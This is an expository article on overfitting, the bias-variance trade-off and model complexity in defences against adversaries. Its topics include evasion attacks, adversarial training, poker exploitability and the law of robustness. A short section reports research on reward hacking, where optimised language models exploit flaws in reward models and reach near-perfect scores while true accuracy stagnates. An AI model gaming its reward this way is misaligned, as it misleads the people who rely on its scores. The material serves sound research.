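# Overfitting and variance as limits on complex defences against adversaries when data is scarce

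## Model complexity, bias, variance and adversaries

Many defences against adversaries are models fitted to past examples. These include spam filters, malware detectors, forecasts of where poachers will strike, and classifiers that screen requests to a language model. Making such a model more complex can help it follow the true pattern more closely and leave an attacker fewer mistakes to exploit. But a more complex model also has more to learn, so when examples are few it may fit chance patterns in the sample and do worse than a simpler model.

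### Fitting and predicting

A learner is a procedure that takes examples, the training data, and returns a model. To measure how well the model does on new cases, its maker sets aside other examples, the test data, before fitting. Mehta, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists*, recommend a random split with most of the data, perhaps 90%, going to training. Error is nearly always higher on the test data than on the training data. *Overfitting* means fitting accidents of the training set, so that the model does worse on new cases than on the training cases.

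The standard theory assumes that training cases and new cases are independent draws from one fixed, unknown distribution, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. An adversary has a strong incentive to violate this assumption.

The model that fits its training data best can make the worst predictions on new data, as an example from Mehta and colleagues shows. They drew 100 points between x = 0 and x = 1, added noise with a standard deviation of 1, and fitted a straight line, a cubic and a tenth-order polynomial. The tenth-order curve came closest to the training points but made the worst predictions on 20 new ones, even when a tenth-order polynomial had generated the data. The new points extended to x = 1.2, and the simpler models' advantage was clearest past x = 1, where there were no training points. With 10,000 training points, the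 tenth-order curve predicted best across the whole training range, but its predictions still became inaccurate soon after x = 1.05.

To see why, imagine drawing many training sets of the same size and fitting the same kind of model to each. *Bias* is the error that remains after averaging the learner's predictions over all these training sets. *Variance* is how much the predictions change from one training set to another. Suppose the outcome at x is y = f(x) + ε, where f is the true function and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². Let $\hat f_D(x)$ be the prediction after training on dataset D, and $\bar f(x)$ the average of that prediction over datasets. The expected squared error at x is then

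$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f_D(x))^2\big] = \big(f(x)-\bar f(x)\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f_D(x)-\bar f(x))^2\big] + \sigma^2$$

The terms on the right are the squared bias, the variance and the noise. No model can remove the noise term. The derivation splits the error into $y-f$, $f-\bar f$ and $\bar f-\hat f_D$, and expands the square. The cross terms average to zero because the noise has mean zero and does not depend on the training set, and because the deviation $\bar f-\hat f_D$ also has mean zero.

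A least-squares polynomial fit with p coefficients to n points has a variance of σ²p/n, averaged over the training inputs, where σ² is the noise variance. A line has two coefficients and a tenth-order curve has eleven, so with 100 points and σ = 1 their variances are 0.02 and 0.11. If the tenth-order curve has no bias, the line still predicts better at those inputs whenever its squared bias is below 0.09. With 10,000 points that threshold falls to 0.0009, so almost any bend in the true function makes the curve the better predictor. Beyond the training range, the variance of a high-order polynomial grows much faster than this formula suggests, which is why the tenth-order curve predicts poorly past x = 1.

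*Understanding Random Forests* (2014) has a similar illustration, with polynomials of degree 1, 5 and 15 fitted to a noisy cosine. The straight lines hardly differ from one training set to the next, but all miss the trend. The degree-15 fits vary widely because they follow the noise. The degree-5 fits fall between the two in both bias and variance.

Classically, for a fixed amount of data, test error is lowest at some intermediate complexity. But the test error of very large neural networks can fall a second time as they grow ("double descent"). The bias-variance decomposition also needs some adapting for classifiers, and *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) adapts it for networks trained to withstand attack.

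### Three meanings of complexity

People may call a model complex because it has many parameters, because it can represent many different functions, or because its designer built a lot of structure into it. The bias-variance argument does not apply to all three in the same way.

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. They are easy to count, and for polynomials the count tracks flexibility well, but in general it can understate or overstate flexibility. A classifier that labels a point by the sign of sin(ax) has one parameter, a, yet there are arbitrarily large sets of points that it can label in every possible way. Conversely, *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) gives the example of a model whose prediction depends only on the sum of its parameters, so having a thousand parameters makes it no more flexible than having one.

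Learning theory usually calls the flexibility of a class of models its capacity. For two-way classification, the standard measure of capacity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight-line separators have lower capacity than quadratic ones, and the class of all polynomial separators has infinite capacity. Sterkenburg and colleagues set out the central theorem, which states that training error is guaranteed to approximate true error for every model in the class, given enough data and whatever the distribution, if and only if the capacity is finite. The guarantee weakens as capacity grows.

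That theorem concerns what a model could represent, and training may favour some of those functions over others. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, fitted a 15th-order polynomial with a penalty that rises with the order of each coefficient, so that the fit uses high-order terms only when the data demand them. Over 100 fits on each of three problems, it did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial at every size of training set. There is a bound to match. Before seeing the data, give each function h a weight P(h), with the weights summing to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error of h exceeds its training error by no more than a multiple of

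$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/P(h)) + \log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

A huge class of functions can therefore carry a useful guarantee, provided that training ends at a function with a large prior weight.

Sterkenburg and colleagues find explanations of this type unsatisfactory because, they argue, no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual model to good generalisation, and appeals to "simplicity" rest on an unstated, substantive assumption about the problem. The bound is compatible with their objection. It holds for any weights fixed in advance, but it is useful only if those weights suit the problem, and a defender with few examples of attack can do little to check that.

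Built-in structure means constraints that the designer imposes before training. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, whereas a fully connected network has a separate weight for every link between one layer and the next. A wide enough fully connected network can imitate any convolutional one, so the convolutional network represents fewer functions. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, proved how much this can reduce the number of training examples needed. In their task the input is d random numbers, and the label records whether the first half or the second half has the larger sum of squares. Fully connected networks under standard training need a number of examples that grows at least as fast as d², while a convolutional network needs the same number for any d. For a small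 colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, d is 3,072 and d² is more than nine million. Li and colleagues designed the task to make the proof work, but they also found a sizeable gap on a similar task with real photographs.

A defence can be elaborate, in the sense that its designers put a lot of knowledge into it, and still need few examples. The kind of *model complexity* that increases variance is flexibility, the range of functions a model can represent. Parameter count is an imperfect measure of flexibility.

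### Three kinds of adversary

An *adversary* is a person or optimising process that chooses inputs or actions to make the defender's model fail.

The adversary that machine-learning researchers have studied most alters an input to a classifier, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) calls an evasion attack. Researchers have fooled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers, and a face-recognition system with printed spectacle frames. The attacker may know everything about the model or may only be able to send it queries. Recent query-only attacks typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data.

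A defender against poachers or smugglers has a limited number of patrols or inspections and must predict where the opponent will go next. The defender models the opponent's behaviour using the opponent's past moves as training data. Without tampering with the model, an opponent who notices the patrols can change that behaviour by going elsewhere.

The remaining adversary has no hostile purpose. Developers of language models often train a *reward model*, a network that learns from human comparisons which of two answers people prefer, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly. The optimiser finds answers that the reward model overrates, simply because they score well. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by letting a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judges. They trained smaller reward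 models on its verdicts and optimised against those. The gold score rose at first and then fell. When they generated n answers and kept the one with the highest score, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here d measures how far the selection has moved from the original model's output, and α and β are fitted constants. The peak is at d = α/(2β), and further optimisation does harm.

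With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Larger models did not pass this threshold with substantially less data, although Gao and colleagues note that other internal results contradicted this finding.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes the decline to strong optimisation, which pushes the language model towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data. The polynomial fails past x = 1 for a similar reason. The problem persists in newer systems, where reward models grade each step of a chain of reasoning. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) found that language models trained on those grades reached near-perfect scores while their true accuracy stagnated.

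### Robust error and adversarial training

Ordinary test error averages a model's loss over cases as they come. Against an attacker who can alter inputs, the relevant quantity is the loss after the most damaging alteration. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the definition that most later work uses:

$$\rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

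Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x is an input with correct label y, L is the loss, and S is the set of permitted changes to the input. For images, S is often every change that shifts no pixel by more than a small amount ε. If L is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, ρ is the *robust error*, the share of cases the model gets wrong when the adversary may make any change in S to each input. Robust error cannot be lower than ordinary error if S includes leaving the input unchanged.

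*Adversarial training* looks for the parameters that minimize this average on the training data, usually with a smoother loss than a count of mistakes. In each round, an attack algorithm starts from a training image and repeatedly changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss, moving the image back into the permitted set whenever it leaves. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered image, which keeps its correct label.

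The attack step is approximate and may miss the worst alteration, in which case the measured robust error is too low. NIST describes a history of published defences that did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. The definition also covers only the changes in S, so a low robust error for small pixel shifts does not guarantee robustness to stickers or spectacle frames.

### Why data about attacks is scarce

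Attacks are usually a small part of what a defender sees. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that sent the inputs it was unsure about to human analysts. The researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 of these inputs, about 2%. Successful evasions also look like ordinary traffic, so nobody labels them as attacks unless something later reveals them.

The phishing sample was also unrepresentative, because the researchers searched only among inputs that the detector had marked as uncertain and so missed any attack that it had confidently passed as harmless. Such records over-represent attacks that the existing defence partly detected. Poaching records have a similar flaw, since rangers find snares only where they patrol.

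More data does not always solve this problem. The identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification in the second half of 2020, but that dataset too contains only attempts that somebody noticed.

Old examples also lose value when attackers change their methods, often in response to a change in the defence, because past and future attacks then no longer come from the same distribution. Collecting data for longer reduces variance only if the older examples still resemble current attacks.

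Adversarial training partly avoids the shortage of attack examples by generating its own. Given a labelled photograph and a rule for permitted changes, an algorithm can produce altered versions that the model misclassifies on demand, so the scarce resource becomes labelled photographs. This works only where someone can write down the rule. Nobody has such a rule for a poacher's next route, or for every phrasing that might get past a language model's safeguards, so defenders in these cases depend much more on past attacks.

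## Why extra complexity is said to pay only when data suffice

The argument against complex defences joins a claim about attackers to a claim about statistics:

1. A model simpler than the world makes errors, and an adversary can find them.
2. A richer model removes some of these errors.
3. The defender must estimate each added element from data, and the error in that estimate shrinks only as the data grow.
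4. An adversary looks for estimation errors too.
5. Data about attacks are scarce.

Beyond some point, each addition to the model creates more exploitable error than it removes, so further complexity weakens the defence. With more data, the model can become more complex before this happens.

### Manheim on exploitable models

Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that simple models are exploitable. Any learner has to simplify, because even the game of Go has too many possible positions to represent. Manheim cites a theorem of Conant and Ashby, which implies that control will be imperfect whenever the system is more complex than the controller's model of it. An opponent with a better model can then steer towards situations where the simpler one fails.

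In one of Manheim's toy cases, the victim wants options with a high true value x but can observe only a noisy measurement of x. The amount of noise depends on a second variable, y, which the victim's model omits and the opponent can see. The opponent selects cases where the noise is large, so the victim chooses options that measured well but are worth little. A real case is Enron, which profited legally because power plant owners knew an electricity market's pricing algorithm and could time their maintenance to manipulate prices.

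Manheim concludes that agents with more accurate models of their opponents will manipulate simple agents. The paper does not make the full argument above, because it does not discuss the scarcity of attack data or how estimation error depends on the number of examples. It therefore gives no reason to stop adding complexity at any particular point. Manheim expects many of these failures to be worse for more sophisticated agents, but because of how complex agents interact rather than variance.

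### A rule with 100 weights

To illustrate the statistical part, suppose the correct output is a weighted sum of 100 inputs, with weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/100. The defender knows the form of the rule but not the weights. The defender estimates the first k weights from n examples and sets the rest to zero. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1/√n. Least squares gives errors of about this size when the inputs are uncorrelated and both the inputs and the noise have a variance of 1.

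The defender's error is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by the difference between its true weight and the weight in use. An adversary who can set every input anywhere between −1 and 1 does the most damage by setting each one to 1 or −1 to match the sign of its difference, so that every term adds to the total. The worst error is therefore the sum of the absolute differences. Ribeiro and Schön (2022) use the same fact in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, and note that a standard attack on neural networks applies it to a linear approximation of the network.

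The average absolute value of a normal error is √(2/π), or about 0.798, times its standard deviation. An omitted weight contributes its full size. The expected worst error is then

$$0.798\,\frac{k}{\sqrt{n}} + \sum_{i=k+1}^{100}\frac{1}{i}$$

The first term is the error from estimating weights, and the second is the error from leaving weights out. For comparison, suppose that no adversary chooses the inputs and each is 1 or −1 at random. Positive and negative errors then partly cancel. The expected squared error is k/n plus the sum of the squares of the omitted weights, and its square root gives the typical size of the error.

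| Weights estimated | Worst error, n = 100 | Typical random error, n = 100 | Worst error, n = 10,000 | Typical random error, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.59 | 0.55 | 3.38 | 0.52 |
| 12 | 3.04 | 0.44 | 2.18 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 7.98 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

With 100 examples, using twelve weights instead of three helps, but using all 100 more than doubles the worst error. A defender who ignored the data and always answered zero would have a worst error of 5.19, which is lower than with all 100 weights. With 10,000 examples, the rule that uses all 100 weights is easily the best of the three.

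Estimating one more weight, of size w, adds 0.798/√n to the expected worst error and removes w. So a weight is worth including only if

$$w > \frac{0.798}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 100 examples, the cut-off is 0.0798. The twelfth weight, 1/12, is above it and the thirteenth, 1/13, is below it, so the best rule has twelve weights. With random inputs, including an extra weight w adds 1/n to the squared error and removes w², so the cut-off is 1/√n. At n = 100 this is 0.1, which equals the tenth weight, so the rules with nine and ten weights are equally good and better than the rest.

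The adversary thus only slightly increases how complex the model should be. The full 100-weight rule becomes the best choice at about 6,400 examples against the adversary and at 10,000 with random inputs. The adversary increases both the loss from omitting weights and the loss from estimating them, but the loss from omission grows by a slightly larger factor. The difference can matter more when many weights lie between the two cut-offs. If all 100 weights were 0.09 and n were 100, the defender should estimate all of them against the adversary and none of them for random inputs.

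A defender cannot apply the cut-off exactly because it depends on the true weights, and using estimates instead works badly for weights near the cut-off. If a weight's true value is zero, its estimate still has a 42% chance of exceeding the cut-off of 0.798/√n in absolute value. That chance is the same however many examples there are, because the cut-off and the noise shrink at the same rate.

### How the cost grows with dimension

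The adversary makes errors far more expensive. With twelve weights and 100 examples, the worst error is about seven times the typical random one. The cost of estimation alone grows in proportion to k against the adversary, but only in proportion to √k with random inputs:

$$0.798\,\frac{k}{\sqrt{n}} \quad\text{against}\quad \sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

If the defender doubles the number of estimated weights, holding this cost constant takes four times as many examples against the adversary and twice as many with random inputs. (Theorists have also proved that robust classification can need many more examples, for classifiers of Gaussian data.)

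The faster growth occurs because the adversary can push every input to its limit, so each new input adds to the total damage the adversary can do. If the length of the input vector is instead capped at 1, the worst squared error is the sum of the squared differences between the true and estimated weights. Its expected value is the same as for random inputs, so the cut-off is again 1/√n and the estimation error grows with √k. Whether extra dimensions are dangerous therefore depends on whether they let the attacker make the input vector longer.

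### What the attacker knows and can change

The example assumes that the adversary knows the sign of every estimation error. These errors arise by chance from the defender's training sample, which the adversary may never have seen. Errors of omission are easier to find, because anyone who knows that the true weights are positive, and which inputs the defender ignores, can set all the ignored inputs to 1.

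If the attacker exploits the ignored inputs but has to guess at the others, the expected error with 100 examples is 2.08 for the twelve-weight rule and 0.80 for the full rule. This reverses the order of the two rules, so the argument for simplicity depends heavily on attackers being able to find estimation errors. Finding them is not hard when a linear rule reveals its numerical output. Setting one input to 1 and the rest to 0 reveals one weight, so 100 queries reveal them all, and an attacker who also knows the true weights then knows every error. A defence that returns little information or limits queries slows the search.

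There is also an assumption about what a change of input does. In the example the correct output changes along with the inputs, as when a borrower raises a credit score by really paying off debts. A borrower who merely hides the debts changes the inputs while the correct answer stays the same. The usual definition of robust error, from Mądry and colleagues, covers this second situation. For a linear model with weights $\hat\beta_i$, where the attacker can change each input by up to δ, Ribeiro and Schön show that the worst squared error on a case with inputs x and correct output y is

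$$\Big(\big|y - x^{\mathsf T}\hat\beta\big| + \delta\sum_i|\hat\beta_i|\Big)^2$$

The attacker now gains from the size of the weights, even if they are exactly right. With every weight known perfectly, random inputs of 1 or −1, and δ = 0.5, the full 100-weight rule has a worst error of 2.59. The rule with only the first twelve weights makes small mistakes even without an attack, but its typical worst error is at most 1.82. Because the weights are already exact, more data would not make the other 88 worth including.

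Ribeiro and Schön give a more extreme case, adapted from earlier work on image classifiers. Each of m inputs carries a weak signal about the output, and the best predictor gives each a weight of 1/√m. Its ordinary squared error is 1/m, which approaches zero as inputs are added. But its weights sum to √m, so its squared error under attack grows at least as fast as δ²m. Part of this growth occurs because the inputs shrink as m grows while δ, the permitted change to each input, stays fixed. Still, the example shows that extra complexity can weaken a defence for a reason unrelated to scarce data.

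### Correlated errors

Estimation errors are rarely independent in practice, but correlation between them does not change the expected worst error if each weight keeps the same standard error. This is because the adversary's damage is a sum of absolute errors, and the expected value of a sum does not depend on correlations between its terms.

Correlation between the inputs matters because it increases the standard errors. If two inputs have a correlation of 0.99 in the training data, least squares can estimate their combined effect well but not their separate effects, and each weight's standard error is about seven times what it would be for uncorrelated inputs. This barely affects ordinary predictions, because an overestimate of one weight usually comes with an underestimate of the other, and the errors mostly cancel when the two inputs move together. An attacker can make the errors add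 up by moving the inputs in opposite directions. With 100 examples, the expected worst error from estimating these two weights is 1.13, compared with 0.16 for uncorrelated inputs, while the typical error on ordinary inputs stays at 0.14, so a test on ordinary data would miss the problem. The danger largely disappears if the attacker has to move the inputs together, perhaps because an odd combination would arouse suspicion.

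### Shrinking the estimates

The defender in the example either uses an estimate in full or discards it. Regularisation offers something in between, by pulling estimates towards zero. With random inputs, the best factor by which to multiply the estimate of a weight w is

$$\frac{w^2}{w^2 + 1/n}$$

With 100 examples, shrinking all 100 estimates by their best factors gives an expected squared error of 0.14, compared with 0.19 for the best cut-off rule and 1 for the unshrunk 100-weight rule. The best factors are different against the adversary, but when they are used, including a weight is still always better than omitting it, so a complex model is never worse than a simple one. However, the best factors depend on the true weights, and a defender with few examples has to guess them or use outside knowledge.

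Training against attacks produces some shrinkage automatically. In linear regression, adversarial training minimises the average of Ribeiro and Schön's expression over the training cases, and that expression rises with the sum of the absolute weights. The lasso, a standard method for fitting models with many inputs and few examples, penalises the same sum. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) bounds the prediction error when most true weights are zero and δ is large enough relative to the noise. *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression* (2024) derives a rate at which the error falls as data accumulate, and also relates it to the lasso. Adversarial training can therefore reduce variance in these linear models. Neural networks have no such simple formula, so whether it does the same for them has to be tested by experiment.

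### Prior knowledge and the number of parameters

Suppose the defender knows that the weights follow the pattern a, a/2, a/3 and so on, but does not know a. The rule still has 100 weights, but the defender has to learn only one number, and all 100 noisy estimates help to determine it. With 100 examples, the expected worst error falls to 0.32, which is about a tenth of the best twelve-weight rule's error and less than the 0.80 that a defender without this knowledge gets from 10,000 examples. If the assumed pattern is wrong, the error this causes remains however much data the defender collects.

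Vaguer knowledge also helps. Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*, studied how well any method can estimate the weights that work best under attack, when the attacker can change the inputs by a limited total length. If all p true weights may matter, the unavoidable squared error is at least of the order of p/n. If only s of them are nonzero, the part due to noise is of the order of

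$$\frac{s\,\big(1+\log(p/s)\big)}{n}$$

If only ten of 1,000 weights are nonzero, the numerator falls from 1,000 to about 56, even if the defender does not know which ten they are.

The same work supports the claim that defending against an adversary requires learning more. If the outputs contain no noise, ordinary regression can recover the true weights exactly from enough examples. The best weights under attack also depend on how the inputs vary together, so the defender has to estimate that too. Xing and colleagues prove that some error remains even without noise. Unlabelled inputs can help with estimating how the inputs vary together.

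A raw count of parameters can mislead in the other direction too. When a linear model has more weights than examples, many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly, and a common procedure chooses the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. For m uncorrelated inputs and n examples, with m greater than n, that sum is approximately

$$\frac{r^2}{m/n} + \frac{\sigma^2}{m/n - 1}$$

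where r² is the sum of the squared true weights and σ² is the noise variance. With r² = 2 and σ² = 1, it falls from 2 when there are twice as many weights as examples to 0.28 when there are eleven times as many. The larger model responds less to changes in its inputs, which makes it more robust to changes of limited total length. (This is related to double descent.)

That robustness may be of little use. At eleven weights per example, the formulas that Ribeiro and Schön use give an ordinary squared error of 2.92, compared with 3 for always answering zero. The larger model resists attacks mainly because it has learned almost nothing. Ribeiro and Schön obtained a better result when the inputs were many noisy measurements of a few hidden quantities. As they added inputs, and therefore parameters, ordinary error and error under attacks of limited total length kept falling, but error under attacks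 that could change every input kept rising.

### The argument in poker

Two-player poker allows a direct test, because researchers can often calculate how badly a strategy could lose. A Nash equilibrium strategy in these games guarantees at least a certain average result, whatever the opponent does. The *exploitability* of any other strategy is how far its average result can fall below that guarantee against an opponent who knows the strategy perfectly.

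Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, tested whether a richer model removes exploitable errors when there is nothing to estimate. They computed equilibrium strategies for simplified versions of Leduc hold'em, a six-card poker game. In one version, neither player could tell a Jack from a Queen in their own hand. The resulting strategy had an exploitability of 272.2 thousandths of a bet per hand in the real game. When both players could distinguish all three ranks, the model was closer to the real game, but exploitability rose to 359.9.

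A smaller game from the same work shows why. A player has one available move, B, and models the opponent as having one reply, against which B earns 5. The real opponent has four replies, but B earns at least 5 against all of them. Suppose a second move, A, is added to the model, and it earns 8 against the modelled reply. The player switches to A, but one of the replies missing from the model reduces the payoff to 0. The added move improves the player's result against the modelled opponent while exposing the player to a loss against the real one. Waugh and colleagues also prove that this cannot happen if the model contains everything the opponent can do. With the opponent fully modelled, letting the player distinguish the three ranks reduced exploitability from 219.3 to 55.2. So a richer model reliably helps only when the opponent is fully modelled, which few defenders can achieve, and partial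 improvements can weaken the defence even with perfect estimates.

Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, estimated how a slightly flawed program called Orange played Texas hold'em by recording how often it took each action in each situation. They then computed strategies on the assumption that the opponent would follow this record with probability p and otherwise play as well as possible, so a higher p meant relying more on the record. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising p made the strategies more exploitable and also less profitable against Orange. Even with a million games, strategies that relied heavily on the record overfitted, doing better and better against the recorded model but worse against the real Orange.

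Their remedy kept the detailed model but varied how much they trusted each part of it. Where they had never observed Orange, they assumed a worst-case opponent, and their trust rose with the number of observations. Ignoring only the situations with no observations did not cure the overfitting, so noisy frequencies were causing harm as well as missing ones. Requiring ten observations did cure it; a large model did no harm once the player stopped relying on the parts with too little data. With only 100 or 1,000 observed games, a version in which trust rose gradually over the first ten observations gained little but became only marginally more exploitable, unless they allowed full trust. The remedy resembles the cut-off rule in the 100-weight example, but it uses the number of observations, which the defender knows, instead of the size of the true effect.

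More observations do not help if the opponent is playing to mislead. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) points out that an opponent may play one way at first to create a false impression and then exploit the response.

In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) found a way to limit the damage from a wrong model, whether noise or deception caused the error. Their program models the opponent, computes a response, and calculates how exploitable that response is in the real game before playing it. It rejects any strategy whose exploitability exceeds a set limit, which was 0.15 chips per hand in Leduc hold'em. Over 36,000 hands of three small games against adaptive opponents, the program never lost more than its calculated limit allowed, up to numerical tolerance. Without a limit, the same program lost 1.79 chips per hand to an opponent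 who always made the best reply.

Scarce data still reduced what the program could gain. Confirming that an opponent takes some action 28% of the time instead of 10% requires about 1,000 observations, and 800 hands supply only tens of observations for each type of situation. Over 24 opponents, the program gained 0.21 chips per hand, when perfect knowledge would have yielded 1.17. Estimation errors reduced its profit but didn't make it unsafe, because it had a safe fallback strategy that required no data about the opponent and the games were small enough to calculate the worst case exactly. Defenders of image classifiers or language models usually have no such fallback and can't calculate the worst case exactly.

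## What extra complexity gains when data are plentiful

With enough examples, the full 100-weight rule became the best choice, but only because the true rule had 100 weights. For neural networks, where nobody knows the form of the true rule, theorists have tried to work out how large a model must be to resist an attacker at all. Their results support the premise that small models are exploitable, though less directly than they may seem to. In one setting, a richer model does worse even with unlimited data, because people react to it.

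### The law of robustness

A function's *Lipschitz constant* is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in input that caused it. If the constant is L, an attacker who moves an input by a distance δ can change the output by at most Lδ. Suppose a model outputs 1 for one class and −1 for the other. Where its output is 1, an attacker must move the input by more than 1/L to reverse the sign, so a low constant guarantees some robustness.

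Solving n equations generally takes n unknowns, so a model needs about n parameters to fit n examples. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, conjectured that a smooth fit takes many more. They proposed that if a network with one hidden layer of k neurons fits n examples with d input numbers and random labels, its Lipschitz constant (its steepest slope) is at least of the order of √(n/k). About n/d neurons are enough for a fit, but the conjecture implies that a smooth fit takes about n, or one per example. When they trained networks on random data, the steepest slope they found in networks with n neurons stayed roughly constant as d grew, but in networks with 10n/d neurons it rose in proportion to √d.

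Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a much more general version. It covers any class of models with p parameters that meets the conditions below, including deep networks. With high probability, every model in the class that fits the training data below the noise level satisfies

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\ge\; C\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

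Here σ² is the noise level, the average variance of the label for a given input, and ε is how far the model's mean squared training error falls below σ². A model that learned only the true pattern would have a training error of about σ², so a model with a lower error must have fitted some of the noise. C depends on the distribution of the inputs and, logarithmically, on other features of the model. When p is close to n, the Lipschitz constant is at least of the order of √d. For the constant not to grow with the dimension d, the model needs about nd parameters, d times as many as it needs just to fit the data.

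### Assumptions and proof

The law requires some noise in the labels, because otherwise the class might include a small, smooth model that fits perfectly. It also requires that the parameters have a limited size and that a small change in them changes the output only slightly. Without these limits, even a single parameter could encode any number of labels, as in the classifier sin(ax). Bubeck and Sellke construct three-layer networks with weights of unlimited size for which the law fails.

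The remaining assumption, *isoperimetry*, concerns the inputs. It states that any smooth function of a random input x almost always stays close to its average:

$$P\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\big)\;\le\; 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{dt^2}{2cL^2}\Big)$$

where c is a constant for the distribution. Uniform distributions on high-dimensional spheres and cubes have this property, as do suitably scaled Gaussians. With d = 3,072, c = 1 and L = 1, the chance that the output differs from its average by 0.1 or more is below one in two million. With L = 10, the bound exceeds 1 and so rules nothing out. In high dimensions, a function has to be steep to vary much over typical inputs.

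Bubeck and Sellke sketch the proof for random labels of 1 and −1. They consider one function f with Lipschitz constant L, fixed before the data are drawn. To fit the labels, f must equal 1 at about half the inputs and −1 at the others. The average of f is at least 1 away from one of these two values, so by isoperimetry a random input produces that value with probability at most about exp(−d/L²). Fitting the labels requires this at about n/2 independent inputs, which has probability at most about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent.

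Now consider a class of N functions. The probability that at least one of them fits is no more than

$$N\exp\!\Big(-\frac{nd}{L^2}\Big)=\exp\!\Big(\log N-\frac{nd}{L^2}\Big)$$

Rounding each parameter slightly barely changes the function, so a class with p parameters of limited size behaves like a finite class of N functions, where log N is about p. A fit is therefore very unlikely unless p is at least about nd/L², or equivalently, L is at least about √(nd/p).

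The bound is close to the best possible. A model with n(d + 1) parameters can fit the data smoothly by storing every training input and its label, and placing a smooth bump at each input with the label as its height. Projecting the inputs onto fewer dimensions first gives smaller but steeper models along the whole curve.

The law still applies when a large network is compressed into a small one. Bubeck and Sellke show that if the compressed networks form a class with few parameters, the size of the original network can improve the trade-off only by a logarithmic factor.

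### The sum for image collections

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each. The product nd is 153.6 million, whereas just fitting the data takes about 50,000 parameters. But the pixels in a photograph are strongly dependent on each other, so images may vary in far fewer than 3,072 ways. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with an *effective dimension* in place of d, and can prove this for some curved surfaces. The table shows √(nd/p) for the full dimension and for an illustrative effective dimension of 30.

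| Parameters | √(nd/p), d = 3,072 | √(nd/p), d = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 | 5.5 |
| 1 million | 12 | 1.2 |
| 10 million | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| 153.6 million | 1.0 | 0.1 |

These figures leave out C and ε/σ, so they can be used to compare model sizes but not to predict any real network's Lipschitz constant. In the last column, a smooth fit needs only about 1.5 million parameters.

Bubeck and Sellke made a similar comparison for MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, accuracy under attack jumped from roughly 10% to 90% at about 200,000 parameters and reached roughly 95% at about 3 million. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law gives about 1 to 10 million parameters, which is closer to these results than the classical rule of one parameter per example. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative. It relies on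 a guessed dimension, treats accuracy on new images as a substitute for training error and smoothness, and measures distance differently from the law.

For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million larger photographs, they suggested that robust models might need 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 100 million to 1 billion in the robustly trained networks of the time. This estimate assumes an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the 200,000 numbers in each image. They also cite a published estimate of about 40, which would require only 560 million parameters, within the range of existing networks. However, they note that data confined to a small region can behave as if the dimension were higher. The law therefore gives little practical guidance on model size until someone can measure the relevant dimension.

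### Data beyond isoperimetry

In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023) replaced the assumption about the inputs with the weaker requirement that they lie in a bounded region. The lower bound then falls to the order of √(n/p). The factor of d disappears because, on arbitrary data, a smooth function need not stay closer to its average as the dimension rises. So p of the order of n may be enough for a smooth fit, although a lower bound cannot prove that it is. Wu and colleagues point out that networks with about a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly, which is 20 parameters per image and less than 1% of nd.

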